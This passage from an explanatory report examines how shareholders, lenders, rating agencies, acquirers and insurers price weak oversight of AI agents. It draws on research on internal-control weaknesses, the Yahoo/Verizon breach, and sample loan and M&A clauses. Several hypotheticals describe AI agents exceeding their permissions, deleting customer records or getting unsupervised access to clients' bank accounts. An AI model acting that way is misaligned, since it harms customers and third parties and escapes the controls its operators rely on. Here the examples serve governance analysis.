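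In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, called the failure of AI agents "a real investment risk" that grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. Rolfes expected it to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower launches and lost trust among business customers, and advised them to check the prospectus for information on safety incidents, governance and testing.

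After the listing, commentary was mostly about growth. The shares fell 6% in early trading on the second day, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) quoted Rolfes on whether a price of about 40 times the past year's sales left any room for disappointment. Stan reports that revenue reached $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. When sales grow that fast, a small change in the growth forecast moves the price more than any plausible discount for weak oversight would.

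The shares have also been too volatile to show a small effect, such as a 2% reaction to news about oversight. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), they rose 10.98% to $91.88 on December 4, which means they had closed slightly below the offering price the day before.

Researchers can at least measure how a listed developer's share price reacts to news. If Anthropic or an outside examiner unexpectedly reported a serious gap in the company's oversight, researchers could run an event study, provided the shares had traded long enough. Ceccarelli and Wang required at least 70 days of trading, which Anthropic will reach in early March 2027.

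## Lenders and credit rating agencies

Loans are easier to study than shares because the contract states the interest rate. Anthropic's shares have moved by more than 10% in a day, which would hide any small discount for poor oversight. When US companies disclosed weak financial controls, banks charged them roughly a quarter of a percentage point more interest and asked for more collateral. Researchers agree more about this effect than about the effect on the cost of equity. Banks and rating agencies now consider AI, but mostly by asking which industries it will help or hurt. Insurance is a partial exception, because some agencies have begun to ask how well insurers govern their AI.

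### Why lenders care about controls

A lender can lose everything it lends but cannot earn more than the agreed interest. Suppose a company that owes $60 million is choosing between two plans. Under the cautious plan, the business will be worth $100 million. Under the risky plan, it will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. The business is worth $100 million on average either way, but the risky plan raises the shareholders' average payoff from $40 million to $45 million and cuts the lenders' from $60 million to $55 million. Giving AI agents wide permissions before anyone has tested them may be a risky plan of this kind, which shareholders would favour and lenders would not.

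*Qualified audit opinions and debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2012) gives this lopsided payoff as a reason to expect lenders to react more strongly than shareholders to bad news about a company's accounts.

Lenders also need reliable accounts to enforce their contracts. A covenant might limit a company's debt to four times its yearly earnings. A company that owes $200 million and earns $48 million is in breach, but if an error adds $4 million to its reported earnings, the lender won't find out. Chen and colleagues cite research in which borrowers breached at least one covenant in 30% of loans, and lenders usually waived the breach or renegotiated the loan. A breach still gives the lender some influence over how the company is run. Chen and colleagues also cite research that found companies in breach invested less and replaced their chief executives more often.

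A bank can ask for information that shareholders never see, such as internal forecasts, and refuse to lend without it, so one might expect banks to learn nothing from a public report on a borrower's controls.

### How weaknesses changed loan terms

Banks did respond to the reports. Kim, Song and Zhang (2011), in *Internal Control Weakness and Bank Loan Contracting*, compared loans to companies with and without weaknesses, using 3,164 yearly observations of loans from 2005 to 2009. All the borrowers had filed Section 404 reports. Companies with weaknesses paid a spread about 28 basis points higher, after allowing for default risk, credit quality and other influences on loan terms.

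To break even, a lender needs a spread of about *pL*, where *p* is the borrower's yearly probability of default and *L* is the fraction of the loan lost in a default. With *L* at 40%, an extra 28 basis points would cover an extra 0.7 percentage points of default probability each year. That seems too much for the risk of fraud alone. On the SEC's figures, a weakness adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to the chance that a fraud is discovered, and a fraud need not bankrupt the company. Kim and colleagues had also adjusted for default risk. They think banks were charging for uncertainty about the borrower before signing, and for the extra work of monitoring and renegotiating the loan afterwards.

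Companies with weaknesses differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also compared similar loans that the same companies took out before and after their first Section 404 report. Spreads rose for companies that disclosed a weakness and fell for those that reported sound controls. A general decline in loan spreads might explain the fall, but not the rise. Companies that later fixed their weaknesses also got cheaper loans. The fall in spreads for companies with sound controls may be the more important result for AI assurance, because it suggests that these borrowers benefited from having an auditor confirm that their controls were good.

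Lenders were also more likely to ask borrowers with weaknesses for collateral, and fewer lenders took part in each loan to them. Several banks often share a large loan, and a bank that knows less about the borrower than the one arranging the deal has reason to stay out.

Banks charged more for company-wide flaws, such as poor governance, than for problems in one account, such as errors in recording inventory. They also relied more heavily on collateral and restrictive covenants when the flaws were company-wide. Kim and colleagues suggest that a bank can use its inside access to check a doubtful account but has more trouble working around a company-wide problem. Likewise, a bank might tolerate one AI agent with excessive permissions, which the borrower can fix quickly, but should worry more about a borrower that has no list of its agents.

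Weak controls also changed how lenders used the borrower's accounts. Costello and Wittenberg-Moerman (2011), in *The Impact of Financial Reporting Quality on Debt Contracting*, found that after a company reported a weakness, lenders used fewer financial covenants and less often tied the interest rate to financial ratios. They relied instead on higher rates, collateral, and clauses tying the rate to the borrower's credit rating. After a restatement, by contrast, lenders monitored managers' actions more tightly but relied on the accounts as much as before. This makes sense because a restatement at least corrects the numbers, while an unrepaired weakness leaves the lender unsure which ones are wrong.

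Kim and colleagues question the result on covenants because that study sampled only companies with weaknesses. In their own data, lenders used fewer financial covenants after Section 404 reports whether or not the borrower had a weakness, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have changed lending generally.

But lenders also moved away from accounting figures when auditors objected to the accounts. Chen and colleagues studied companies that received anything other than a plain clean opinion on their accounts between 1992 and 2009. Lenders then used 4.4% fewer financial covenants and 2.6% more general ones, which restrict things like investment and asset sales. They also lent less and asked for collateral more often. The spread rose by almost 18 basis points. On loans made in the three years after the auditor returned to a clean opinion, it was still 8.6 basis points above its original level, so borrowers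 did not immediately get the full benefit of fixing the problem.

The effect of a bad opinion was about the same whether it came from one of the largest audit firms or a smaller one. This is mildly encouraging for new firms that want to examine AI oversight, because lenders may take their criticisms seriously even before they have a reputation. A clean report from an unknown firm may carry less weight, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which young companies audited by one of the largest firms borrowed more cheaply.

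### Traded bonds and the banks behind them

Bondholders have less access to a company than its bank does, so they should learn more from a public report. *Internal Control Disclosures, Monitoring, and the Cost of Debt* (Dhaliwal, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) studied 577 companies with traded bonds, 46 of which disclosed a material weakness in their first Section 404 report. For each company, it measured the gap between the yield on its bonds and the yield on US government bonds of the same maturity, over the 45 days before the report and the 45 days after. It then compared how that gap changed at companies with weaknesses and at the others.

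The average effect was an increase of 0.24 percentage points, close to the 28 basis points that banks charged. But it was only marginally significant. If weaknesses made no difference, an increase at least that large would still turn up about one time in ten, and some reasonable changes to the method made the result weaker. The average also concealed large differences between companies:

| | Effect of disclosing a weakness on the bond spread | Companies with weaknesses |
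|---|---|---|
| All companies | +0.24 points | 46 |
| Rated by S&P or Moody's | +0.06 | 33 |
| Unrated | +0.80 | 13 |
| With a bank loan | −0.31 | 32 |
| Without a bank loan | +1.43 | 14 |

The effects for rated companies and for those with bank loans were small and indistinguishable from zero. When Dhaliwal and colleagues tested both kinds of monitoring together, having a bank loan still made a difference but having a rating did not. Some groups in that test were tiny. Only five companies had a weakness and a bank loan but no rating.

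Bondholders may have reacted so little at companies with bank loans because the banks had already alerted them. Listed companies have to disclose the terms of their loans, so bondholders can see when a bank is worried. Before the reports came out, bonds of companies that would later disclose a weakness already had higher spreads than other companies' bonds, by 3.22 points among companies with bank loans and 1.69 among those without. So if a few banks learned to examine a borrower's AI oversight, bondholders could benefit without doing the work themselves.

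As with shares, disclosure mattered most when it came as a surprise. Spreads rose by 1.36 points at companies that had seemed unlikely to have a weakness but did not rise at those that had seemed likely to have one. Spreads rose by about 1.5 points at companies that filed their first report late, though there were only 11 of them. Moody's regarded lateness as a sign of the most serious control problems.

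Moody's also said it would generally ask its rating committee to consider a downgrade if a reported weakness affected the company as a whole, but generally not if it affected particular accounts or transactions. It expected to change few ratings because it believed they already reflected poor controls. The data mostly support this. Of 30 rated companies with weaknesses, only two were rated A− or better before disclosing them, and the only change in the distribution afterwards was one company's move from the BB range to the B range. Dhaliwal and colleagues found no significant link between disclosure and downgrades, although another study they cite did find one.

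Debt gives clearer results than shares mainly because researchers can observe the cost of borrowing but have to infer the cost of equity. A loan contract states the spread, and a bond's yield follows from its price and its promised payments. The three 2011 studies covered bank loans and bonds, audited and unaudited disclosures, and periods from 90 days to about four years. All found that borrowing became more expensive after a company disclosed a weakness.

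However, researchers see only the loans that banks agreed to make, so average spreads leave out companies whose controls were so bad that banks refused to lend to them. The findings also conflict. *SOX 404 and debt contracting value of accounting information* examined 1,173 companies that took out syndicated loans both before and after they began complying with Section 404. If the rules had made accounts more trustworthy, banks should have relied on them more when setting interest rates. Instead, spreads became less sensitive to reported profitability, and the companies that disclosed weaknesses did not account for the change. The study concludes that lenders learned little from the disclosures. This is hard to reconcile with the higher spreads that Kim and colleagues found after disclosure, although a bank could charge a company more for a weakness while giving less weight to every borrower's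 reported profits.

### How banks have reacted to AI

The best evidence on what banks think about AI comes from their own estimates of default risk, which they use to set interest rates and credit limits. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, uses a credit register in which banks report how likely each borrower is to default within a year. The paper covers unlisted companies outside the financial sector in Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 2021 to 2024, with about 6.8 million observations.

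After ChatGPT's release, banks became more optimistic about companies in industries highly exposed to AI. When public attention to AI rose by one standard deviation, as measured by Google searches and views of Wikipedia pages, the estimated default risk of companies in the most exposed quarter of industries fell by about 5% relative to other companies. A 5% fall would reduce a borrower's chance of default from 2% to 1.9%. If the lender expects to lose 40% of the loan in a default, the spread justified by the formula *pL* would be about 4 basis points lower.

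This result is about competition and productivity rather than AI oversight. Most of the exposure measures compare what AI systems can do with the tasks that workers in an industry perform. None of them records whether a particular company uses AI. Suppose one accounting firm gives an untested agent access to its clients' bank accounts, while a competitor tests its agents and logs everything they do. The study would give both firms the same exposure score. A bank that lowers its default estimate for the whole industry would reward both, including the firm that didn't test its agent.

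Banks did distinguish between some borrowers. They cut estimated default risk by about 7% for companies that relied less on labour, but by only about 3% for those that relied on it more. Buchetti and colleagues suggest that AI threatens labour-reliant businesses as much as it saves them money. Banks also became less confident in market leaders. Relative to the smallest company borrowing from the same bank in the same highly exposed market, the leader's estimated default risk rose by about 8% and it drew 3.8% less credit. So banks can reassess individual borrowers because of AI, even if they have done so based on market position rather than the quality of the borrower's controls.

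Banks with expertise in the borrower's industry, meaning that at least 10% of their corporate lending was already in it, cut their default estimates by 11–16% more than other banks lending to the same company. Banks with a long relationship with the borrower judged it much as other banks did. A bank that has known a company for 20 years may therefore be no better than a new lender at judging the company's AI agents, unless it hires people who understand them.

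Buchetti and colleagues show that banks revised their estimates, but they don't yet know whether the banks are right. The study doesn't establish that AI made these industries safer, or which side was right where specialists and other banks disagreed. Its data end in 2024, so we can infer little from them about how banks would react to an accident like the July 2026 break-in.

### What rating agencies have said about AI

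Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Fitch, one of the three largest, published a stress test of AI's effect on credit ratings in October 2026. According to Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026), Fitch considered three bad outcomes and gave each a 10–20% chance of occurring within five years. In the first, AI undermines established companies faster than they can adapt. In the second, AI earns less than expected and investment in it falls. In the third, lenders and investors lose money on companies exposed to AI.

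Fitch applied these scenarios to 107 sub-sectors. About 86% scored 40 or below, which Beinsure describes as a limited effect on ratings. The other 14 scored 60 or 80, so Fitch could downgrade companies in them by one or more notches (steps on its scale) if the scenario came true. Outsourced business services did worst, at 80. Retail banks and private wealth managers scored 40, which still signals a possible one-notch downgrade under an adverse scenario, according to Randall (2026), in *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks*. Insurers scored 20, according to Alves (2026), in *Fitch*.

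None of the three scenarios in Fitch's test involves a failure of oversight. If a company's agents deleted its customer records, that would not count as disruption, over-investment or impairment. The test also scored whole sub-sectors, so a company could not have improved its score by supervising its agents better. Companies that run other firms' IT and cybersecurity scored 60, but that reflects the risk that AI will take over their work.

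Most other statements by the agencies also concern business prospects. Alex Griffiths, who heads Fitch's ratings of financial institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, is still asking which business models are most vulnerable to disruption in Griffiths (2026), *Fitch Ratings’ Alex Griffiths*, published in December. Moody's has mapped AI's effects on corporate credit up to 2030, weighing possible gains against disruption in each sector. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026), S&P expected no wave of downgrades among software companies because AI's effects would be gradual and vary from company to company. Fitch's unusually blunt warning about AI in July was about a fall in the stock market, as The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk* reports.

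Fitch comes closer to considering AI oversight when it analyzes banks and other financial institutions. TechNode Global reports that Fitch includes operational risk in this analysis and expects that risk to rise as these institutions use AI more widely. But Fitch does not consider AI a near-term driver of their ratings.

Morningstar DBRS, a smaller agency, has made AI governance part of how it assesses insurers. Dreff, Sethi and Alvarez (2025), in *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI for Growth and Profitability*, explain that AI affects its ratings through two existing parts of the assessment, the strength of the insurer's business and its risk profile. They are most concerned about insurers that use AI extensively to decide whom to insure and at what price, because mistakes there directly reduce profits. Insurers could also face class actions if an AI system rejects claims for bad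 reasons. They look for protections such as data governance, testing and human oversight, which are much of what an examiner of AI oversight would check. They warn that smaller insurers may have fewer resources for these protections, and that some insurers use AI extensively without any policy on how staff may use data.

*AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the agency was treating AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers and reinsurers. *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings* (Mills, 2026) describes the agency's main question as whether insurers' governance is keeping pace with their use of AI. S&P seems to hold a similar view, since *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards* (Recamara, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to S&P. Fitch's low score for insurers is consistent with these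 views, because AI may pose little threat to insurance as a whole while badly run systems ruin a few insurers.

However, Morningstar DBRS reportedly expects weak governance to harm the insurer itself, through higher expenses, slower claims service and a weaker competitive position. An AI agent that harmed third parties would affect the insurer's rating only if the insurer had to pay for the damage or lost business because of it.

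An agency can say it will consider a risk without changing any ratings. Dreff and colleagues warned that badly managed AI could have "negative credit rating implications", but their commentary did not change any insurer's rating. Such a warning may persuade insurers to prepare better answers for the analysts, but it doesn't raise their borrowing costs until a rating changes or investors expect it to. AI has put more conventional pressure on the credit of Oracle, which has borrowed heavily while building data centres. Its debt passed $100 billion, and Syz Group's *Will AI-driven capex raise corporate leverage in the coming years?* names that debt and Oracle's negative cash flow, both of which bondholders can find in the accounts, as the main pressure points.

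Agencies would struggle to check AI oversight even if they gave it more weight. Morningstar DBRS states in its disclaimer that it does not audit the information it receives and cannot independently verify all of it. An insurer with a detailed AI policy but careless staff might therefore satisfy an analyst. An agency could ask for an independent examination before counting a company's governance in its favor. It could also use Moody's old distinction and send a case to the rating committee only when the problem affected the whole company, for example if nobody could switch off its AI agents.

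### Writing AI oversight into a loan

A lender can write its own requirements into a loan without waiting for a new law or a rating agency. Chen and colleagues cite a 1983 study that found banks required audited accounts from private companies with no legal duty to produce them. Banks could ask for a report on AI oversight in the same way, including from private AI developers that borrow but have no duty to report to the SEC. Some banks may already be asking about AI agents without outsiders knowing.

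A clause for a five-year loan might work as follows:

1. It covers any AI agent that can move money, change customer records or alter the borrower's main software.
2. The borrower must tell the lender within ten business days if such an agent exceeds its permissions and causes a loss of more than $1 million or reaches someone else's data.
3. Once a year, the borrower must give the lender an independent examiner's report on its AI oversight.
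4. If the examiner finds a serious deficiency and the borrower does not repair it within 90 days, the spread rises by 20 basis points until the examiner confirms the repair.
5. After 180 days, the borrower must suspend the agents concerned. If it does not, or if it has concealed an incident, it is in breach of the loan.

Lenders already use most of these mechanisms. They adjust interest rates when a borrower's financial ratios or credit rating change. In a sustainability-linked loan, the spread depends on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets, such as reducing its carbon emissions. These loans are the nearest precedent for an AI clause because they tie the cost of borrowing to conduct that may have little to do with the borrower's ability to repay.

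Sustainability-linked loans also show how such a clause could fail. The borrower helps choose the targets, so it can propose ones it expects to meet anyway. The lender has little reason to object if it wants the business and would like to advertise the loan as sustainable. The interest rate adjustment is usually only a few basis points. On a $100 million loan, 5 basis points come to $50,000 a year, which might not cover an examination of the borrower's AI oversight. The lender also earns more interest if the borrower misses a target, even though it is supposed to want the target met.

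AI oversight would be harder to write into a loan contract than carbon emissions. A company can count its emissions in tonnes under published rules, and they rarely double in a week. AI oversight has no comparable unit, and a borrower could replace the model behind all its agents the day after an examination. The contract could require a new examination after every major change, but the lender and the borrower would then argue about which changes were major.

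The clause above ties the interest rate to the examiner's findings about the controls. A simpler clause that raised the rate after a certain number of reported incidents would penalize companies with better monitoring. Suppose the agents at two companies each exceed their permissions ten times a year. The first company's monitoring catches eight of these incidents and the second company's catches two. If the rate rises after three reported incidents, only the first company pays more.

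Companies would still be tempted to hide what they know, as they are with financial weaknesses. The 90 days for repairs reduce that temptation, because a company that reports a problem and fixes it in time pays no extra interest. Treating concealment as a breach reduces it further. A clause that let the lender demand repayment after any serious incident would increase the temptation by making it ruinous to report one. It could also take away the borrower's funding just when the borrower needed cash to repair its systems and compensate the people it had harmed.

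The threat of breach may be weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues cite research in which companies renegotiated 90% of long-term loans at least once before they fell due, so a borrower will probably get a chance to negotiate away an inconvenient AI clause. A borrower with several banks competing for its business could refuse the clause from the start. Lenders are more likely to secure these clauses from smaller or weaker companies, which matter less if the largest AI risks come from large developers.

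Collateral can also protect a lender without making an accident less likely. Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets and $3 billion of debt, and its AI agents cause $9 billion of damage to other people. It then owes $12 billion. If the lenders have no collateral, they rank equally with the victims, and everyone recovers about 83% of what they are owed. The lenders lose $0.5 billion and the victims lose $1.5 billion. If the loans are fully secured, the lenders recover everything and the victims lose $2 billion. Banks asked for collateral more often when a borrower's financial controls were weak. If they respond to weak AI oversight the same way, they will have less to lose from an accident and less reason to insist that the borrower prevent it.

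## Acquirers and the terms of deals

There is only limited evidence that acquirers pay less for companies with weak financial controls, though one would expect them to price weak controls more accurately than anyone else. Unlike a bank, an acquirer has no collateral to protect it. It takes over the target's systems and staff, and usually the liability for anything they have already done wrong. It can also ask the target questions that shareholders cannot. In the best-known price cut after a security failure, Verizon paid about 7% less for Yahoo's main business. Buyers' lawyers have begun to ask how targets supervise their AI systems, but the warranties they recommend mostly cover ownership, data and legal compliance.

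### How a buyer charges for a weakness

Before buying a company, a careful buyer inspects it, which is called due diligence. Much of the purchase contract deals with problems the inspection might have missed. In the representations and warranties, the seller states facts about the company, for example that it has paid its taxes, and has to compensate the buyer if they are false. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit, even if the buyer knew about it. To make sure there is money for these claims, the two sides can put part of the price in escrow, where a third party holds it until the time for claims runs out. The buyer may also have a right to cancel the purchase if a serious enough problem emerges before the deal closes.

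Suppose a buyer has offered $200 million for a software company and discovers that an AI agent was able to edit customers' records for six months while nobody kept logs. The buyer sees a 10% chance that the agent did $20 million of damage, so it asks for $2 million off the price. The seller knows the agent better, puts the chance at 2%, and thinks $400,000 would be fair. The seller can instead leave $20 million in escrow against claims from those customers. This fully covers the buyer, and the seller expects to lose only $400,000 plus the cost of waiting for the money. A seller who privately put the chance at 30% would rather take the price cut. The buyer can therefore learn something about the risk from the terms the seller will accept.

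*Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, summarizes a study of more than 2,300 sales of private companies. In 2025, the median amount held in escrow for such claims was 10% of the price in deals without warranty insurance and 0.5% in deals with it. On a $200 million sale, that is $20 million without insurance and $1 million with it. About 72% of contracts also set a minimum loss before the buyer could claim, so most buyers would get nothing for a minor lapse in oversight.

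### Weak controls at the target

Darrough, Huang and Zur (2012), in *Internal Control Weaknesses in the Market for Corporate Control*, studied deals announced between 2003 and 2008. In 155 of them, the target had disclosed a material weakness in its latest quarterly or annual report. The researchers compared these targets with two groups that had disclosed none, one with the characteristics that usually go with weak controls and the other matched on industry, year and deal size.

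| Targets | Premium over market price | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed a weakness | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Similar characteristics, none disclosed | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| Same industry, year and deal size, none disclosed | 23.3% | 11.8% |

On these figures, buyers paid about 7% less in total, or an average of $28–29 million less a deal, for a company with a disclosed weakness than for another with the same market value. This was in addition to any discount already reflected in the share price. Buyers apparently did not pay less for companies that merely looked likely to have weak controls, which suggests that the disclosure itself mattered.

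The last column is odd, though, because shares in a target normally rise by roughly the premium the buyer is offering or a little less, and these rose by much more. Darrough and colleagues think investors were anticipating the gains from fixing a badly run company. But shareholders who sell for cash get only the offer price, however much the company improves afterwards. Alternatively, news of some bids may have leaked a day early. The three-day return would include the resulting jump, but the premium would not, because the study measured it against the price on the day before the announcement. Part of the discount would then be an artefact of the measurement.

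The target results come from a working paper. The article that Darrough, Huang and Zur published in 2018, *Acquirer Internal Control Weaknesses in the Market for Corporate Control*, covers only acquirers. A later study, *Informativeness of internal control weakness disclosure on acquirers’ M&A decisions*, is consistent with the target results. In it, Chan, Mo and Yorke (2024) found that acquirers offered lower premiums for targets with disclosed weaknesses, and paid less of the price in cash and more in shares. Paying in shares works a bit like an escrow, because if the target's former owners end up with 20% of the combined company, they bear 20% of any hidden loss.

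Skaife and Wangerin (2013), in *Target Financial Reporting Quality and M&A Deals that Go Bust*, found almost the opposite. They scored targets on features that earlier research had linked to unreliable accounts, whether or not the company had disclosed a weakness. Acquirers offered higher premiums for targets with less reliable accounts. These deals were more likely to be renegotiated or collapse, and the targets in failed deals were more likely to restate their accounts after the deal was announced.

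The two results can both be true. A buyer of a listed company usually bases its first offer mainly on public information and checks the accounts thoroughly only after signing. If the target has disclosed a weakness, the buyer can allow for it in the first offer. But if the target has published unreliable accounts without a warning, the buyer may believe them, offer too much, and try to recover some of the excess later. A study of opening offers would miss that later attempt. *The Role of Accounting Quality in the M&A Market* finds that deals for targets with better accounting are resolved faster and are more likely to go through, which fits this explanation.

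AI oversight is currently much closer to the undisclosed case. Few companies publish anything specific about it, so a buyer will learn of a deficiency during the inspection or not at all. Wangerin's *M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations* found that acquirers that did less inspection were less profitable afterwards and more likely to write down what they had bought.

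### Weak controls at the acquirer

Sellers don't penalize an acquirer for its own weak controls and may even benefit from them, because a buyer with bad internal information can easily pay too much. In Darrough and colleagues' working paper, the 282 acquirers with disclosed weaknesses paid an average premium of 29%, compared with 23–24% in the two comparison groups. Their shares had an average abnormal return of −1.43% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.60% and 1.13% for the comparison groups.

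The published study extended the period to 2014 and covered 381 deals by acquirers with disclosed weaknesses. *M&A Buyers Pay a Premium for Their Weak Financial Controls* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) puts the overpayment at $46.6 million a deal, relative to acquirers matched on industry, year and deal value. Over the next two years, the acquirers with weaknesses also had lower share returns and lower returns on operating assets.

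However, similar acquirers that had disclosed no weakness in their controls paid premiums just as high. Companies that tend to have weak controls may therefore overpay for other reasons, or the similar acquirers may have had weaknesses that went unreported. Shareholders still reacted considerably worse when the acquirer had disclosed a weakness. Acquirers that reported repairing their controls paid about the same premiums as acquirers with sound controls, and shareholders reacted to both groups' deals in about the same way. As with the cost of equity, new management could explain some of that improvement.

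Harp and Barnes (2018), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Acquisition Performance*, study acquirers that had disclosed weaknesses under Section 302 and argue that poor internal information makes acquisitions turn out worse. A dissertation with the same title describes two ways this could happen. Managers may choose the wrong target because their forecasts are wrong, or choose a good target and integrate it badly. The dissertation finds that weak controls at the acquirer predict worse operating performance and lower share returns after the deal.

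These studies show what a company with weak controls loses through its own mistakes, whereas the target studies show what a counterparty charges for weak controls. Both could apply to AI. A company might overpay for a takeover if it lets an unchecked agent build the sales forecasts, and it could spread a problem from one business to the other if it gives its agents access to the acquired company's systems on the first day.

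### Yahoo and Verizon

In December 2014, Yahoo's security team determined that hackers linked to Russia had copied the personal data of at least 108 million users, and probably of all its users. The team told senior managers and lawyers within days, but they did not tell the company's auditors, outside lawyers or investors, according to the SEC's order. Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba, filed the order when it settled the case (Altaba 2018). For nearly two years, Yahoo's reports had described a large data breach as something that might happen.

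In the summer of 2016, the telecommunications company Verizon was negotiating to buy Yahoo's operating business and asked about past data breaches. Yahoo sent a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. It did not mention a much larger one, either in the spreadsheet or on a call Verizon requested to discuss the four. In the purchase agreement of July 23, which set a price of $4.83 billion, Yahoo warranted that it knew of no breach that could reasonably be expected to have a material adverse effect on the business. By then, Yahoo's new security chief had concluded that hackers had probably stolen the entire user database, and had told at least one senior manager.

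In September 2016, Yahoo disclosed the 2014 theft, which affected 500 million accounts, and later that year it announced a separate breach from 2013. By February 2017, Verizon's chief executive had suggested a price cut of up to $925 million, or 19%, according to Reuters' *Verizon Wanted a Much Bigger Discount on Its Yahoo Bid* (2017). Yahoo's board rejected a cut that large, and the companies agreed on a cut of $350 million, or 7.25% of the original price.

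Verizon and Yahoo also divided the future costs of the breaches. Under the terms Verizon announced, Yahoo would pay half of any cash liabilities arising after the sale from private lawsuits over the breaches and from government investigations other than the SEC's. It would pay for shareholder lawsuits and SEC investigations in full. Verizon gave up the right to refuse to close the deal because of the breaches.

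The division of later costs proved sensible. In October 2017, four months after the deal closed, Yahoo raised its estimate of the 2013 breach from 1 billion accounts to all 3 billion, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A price agreed in February could not have allowed for that. In 2018, Altaba paid a $35 million penalty to settle SEC charges of misleading investors, without admitting or denying them. Yahoo had also agreed to pay $80 million to settle a shareholder class action, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*.

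The 7.25% price cut is an unreliable guide to what other acquirers would deduct for poor oversight, because hackers had already stolen the data, Yahoo had concealed one of the thefts, and the figure came out of a single negotiation that began at 19%. The day after the September disclosure, Yahoo's shares fell by 3%, or nearly $1.3 billion, almost four times the eventual price cut. But shareholders also faced the risk of lawsuits and of losing the sale altogether.

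The case counts against the idea that acquirers will find problems that investors miss. Verizon asked the right question but got a false answer, and it learned the truth at the same time as the public. It could renegotiate because the deal had not yet closed.

### What sellers warrant about AI

AI began appearing in purchase agreements fairly recently. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) counted 73 clauses mentioning it in publicly filed deals between January and late July 2024, compared with around 55 in each of the three previous full years. Wertman (2025), in *M&A targets can’t avoid AI disclosure much longer*, reports that targets were by then frequently making formal statements about AI. Some denied using it, while others described full governance frameworks covering legal compliance, data, intellectual property and limits on model training. Wertman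 wrote for Noetica, which sells software for tracking deal terms, and gave no figures for how common each kind of statement was. He expected buyers to stop believing the denials, since employees use AI whether or not their employer has a policy on it.

The law firm Foley Hoag's guide *M&AI* lists four subjects for AI warranties: compliance with the law, ownership of the technology and its training data, the quality and security of data, and the ability to maintain the systems after the sale. None of these covers the supervision of agents. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (2026) does advise buyers to ask for details of human oversight and model governance, along with a full inventory of AI systems and a history of incidents. But its sample warranty covers less. The seller states that it has supplied a complete list of its material AI systems, with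 their purpose, data, suppliers and known incidents, and that to its knowledge the systems comply with the law in all material respects.

A seller could truthfully sign that warranty even if its agents had far more access than they needed and nobody was watching them, provided nothing had gone wrong yet. A warranty about oversight would have to describe the controls. The seller might state that every agent able to move money or change customer records works within written permissions, that the company logs each agent's actions, and that a named employee can shut each agent off. If any of these statements proved false and caused a loss, the buyer could make a claim against the seller.

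Lawyers have a good reason to concentrate on ownership and data. A buyer can tighten an agent's permissions in the week after the deal closes, but it can't easily replace a model trained on data the target had no right to use. A gap in oversight therefore lowers the target's value only by the cost of fixing it plus the damage already done. When a target's value lies in its own AI technology, Haynes Boone recommends warranties on the ownership of the models, the training data and the protections around them, rather than broad statements about AI use.

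Another of Haynes Boone's sample clauses is more useful for oversight. It bars the seller from introducing a material new AI system, or materially changing an existing one, between signing and closing without the buyer's written consent. This protects the buyer against the risk that the system will change after inspection, a risk that a lender faces for the whole life of a loan. The firm also suggests special escrows or price adjustments for AI risks found during the buyer's inspection.

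Sellers may resist going further. According to Fasken, the share of private deals with no cybersecurity warranty rose from 5% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, perhaps because AI was changing the risk so quickly. This is a large change for one year and could have other causes. But sellers who won't give a warranty about cybersecurity are unlikely to give one about their AI agents.

Neither Haynes Boone nor Foley Hoag cites a buyer that cut its price or withdrew over a target's AI oversight. Buyers of private companies seldom explain their prices publicly, so there may have been cases that outsiders never heard about.

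### Warranty insurance

In many deals, an insurer has taken over much of the seller's liability for false warranties. The buyer takes out a policy that covers this risk, and the seller can keep nearly all the sale proceeds. Fasken reports such insurance in about 46% of the deals it studied. Mondaq reports that 63% of contracts in an American Bar Association study referred to it, up from 55% two years before.

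Warranty insurance weakens the seller's incentive to oversee its AI well. In 57% of the insured deals in Fasken's study, the seller's warranties did not survive the closing, so an honest seller would generally owe nothing if they later proved wrong. But the insurer then has a reason to investigate, and Foley Hoag reports that insurers have started making their own inquiries into targets' AI. It also reports that the first AI exclusions have appeared in policies.

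Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) describes how far the exclusions could go, though these are mostly predictions. An insurer might exclude only a known problem, such as one data set or one customer's claim. If the buyer's inspection was incomplete, the insurer might exclude every loss from the development, use, governance or performance of the target's AI. Some insurers may adopt "absolute" exclusions for anything connected with AI, as some general liability insurers have done. Fasken also explains that records of testing, performance benchmarks, monitoring and human oversight might persuade an insurer to offer cover. The law firm Holland & Hart says that gaps in the inspection also lead to broader exclusions, or to a refusal to quote, for financial, tax, environmental and legal risks.

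An exclusion could give sellers a direct reason to pay for an independent examination. Suppose the insurer on the $200 million deal refuses to cover AI, and the buyer demands a special escrow of $10 million for 18 months. If the seller could earn four percentage points a year more on that money elsewhere, the delay costs it $600,000 before anyone makes a claim. The seller would therefore benefit from buying an examiner's report that satisfied the insurer, as long as the report cost less than that. An absolute exclusion would remove this incentive, because the insurer would refuse to cover AI however careful the seller had been.

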